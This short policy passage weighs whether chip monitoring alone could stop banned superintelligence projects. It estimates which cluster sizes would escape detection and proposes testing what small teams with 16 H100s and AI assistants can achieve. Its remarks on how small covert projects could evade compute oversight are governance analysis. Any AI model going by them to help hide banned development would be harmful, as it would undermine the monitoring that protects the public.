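Governments could do without most surveillance of people if monitoring chips were enough to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. Whether it would be enough depends on how small a project could build one, or could find a way to build one with little computing power.

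If a banned AI project needs 10,000 H100s, the size and electricity use of its data centre will probably reveal it, and interviews and stings would add little. To find a project that uses a few hundred chips, governments would need sales records and informants. A group with only a handful of chips, which has been enough to develop many past innovations, would probably escape chip monitoring until it needed a bigger cluster to test its ideas at full scale.

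Before deciding how many people to watch, governments could test how much skilled researchers can do with little hardware. They could give several teams 16 H100s each, in a secure building, and a year to train the most capable model they could. If no team came close to the frontier, there would be a strong case for leaving researchers alone and inspecting only chips. If one did, the falling hardware limit would already be a practical problem, and governments would have to choose between watching researchers, watching small computers and accepting a weaker ban.

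The teams should have AI systems to help them, since a secret project would have them too. If those systems could do the research on their own, a secret project could run with hardly any people. Interviews, employment records and lie detectors would then not reveal it, and governments could monitor only the chips.
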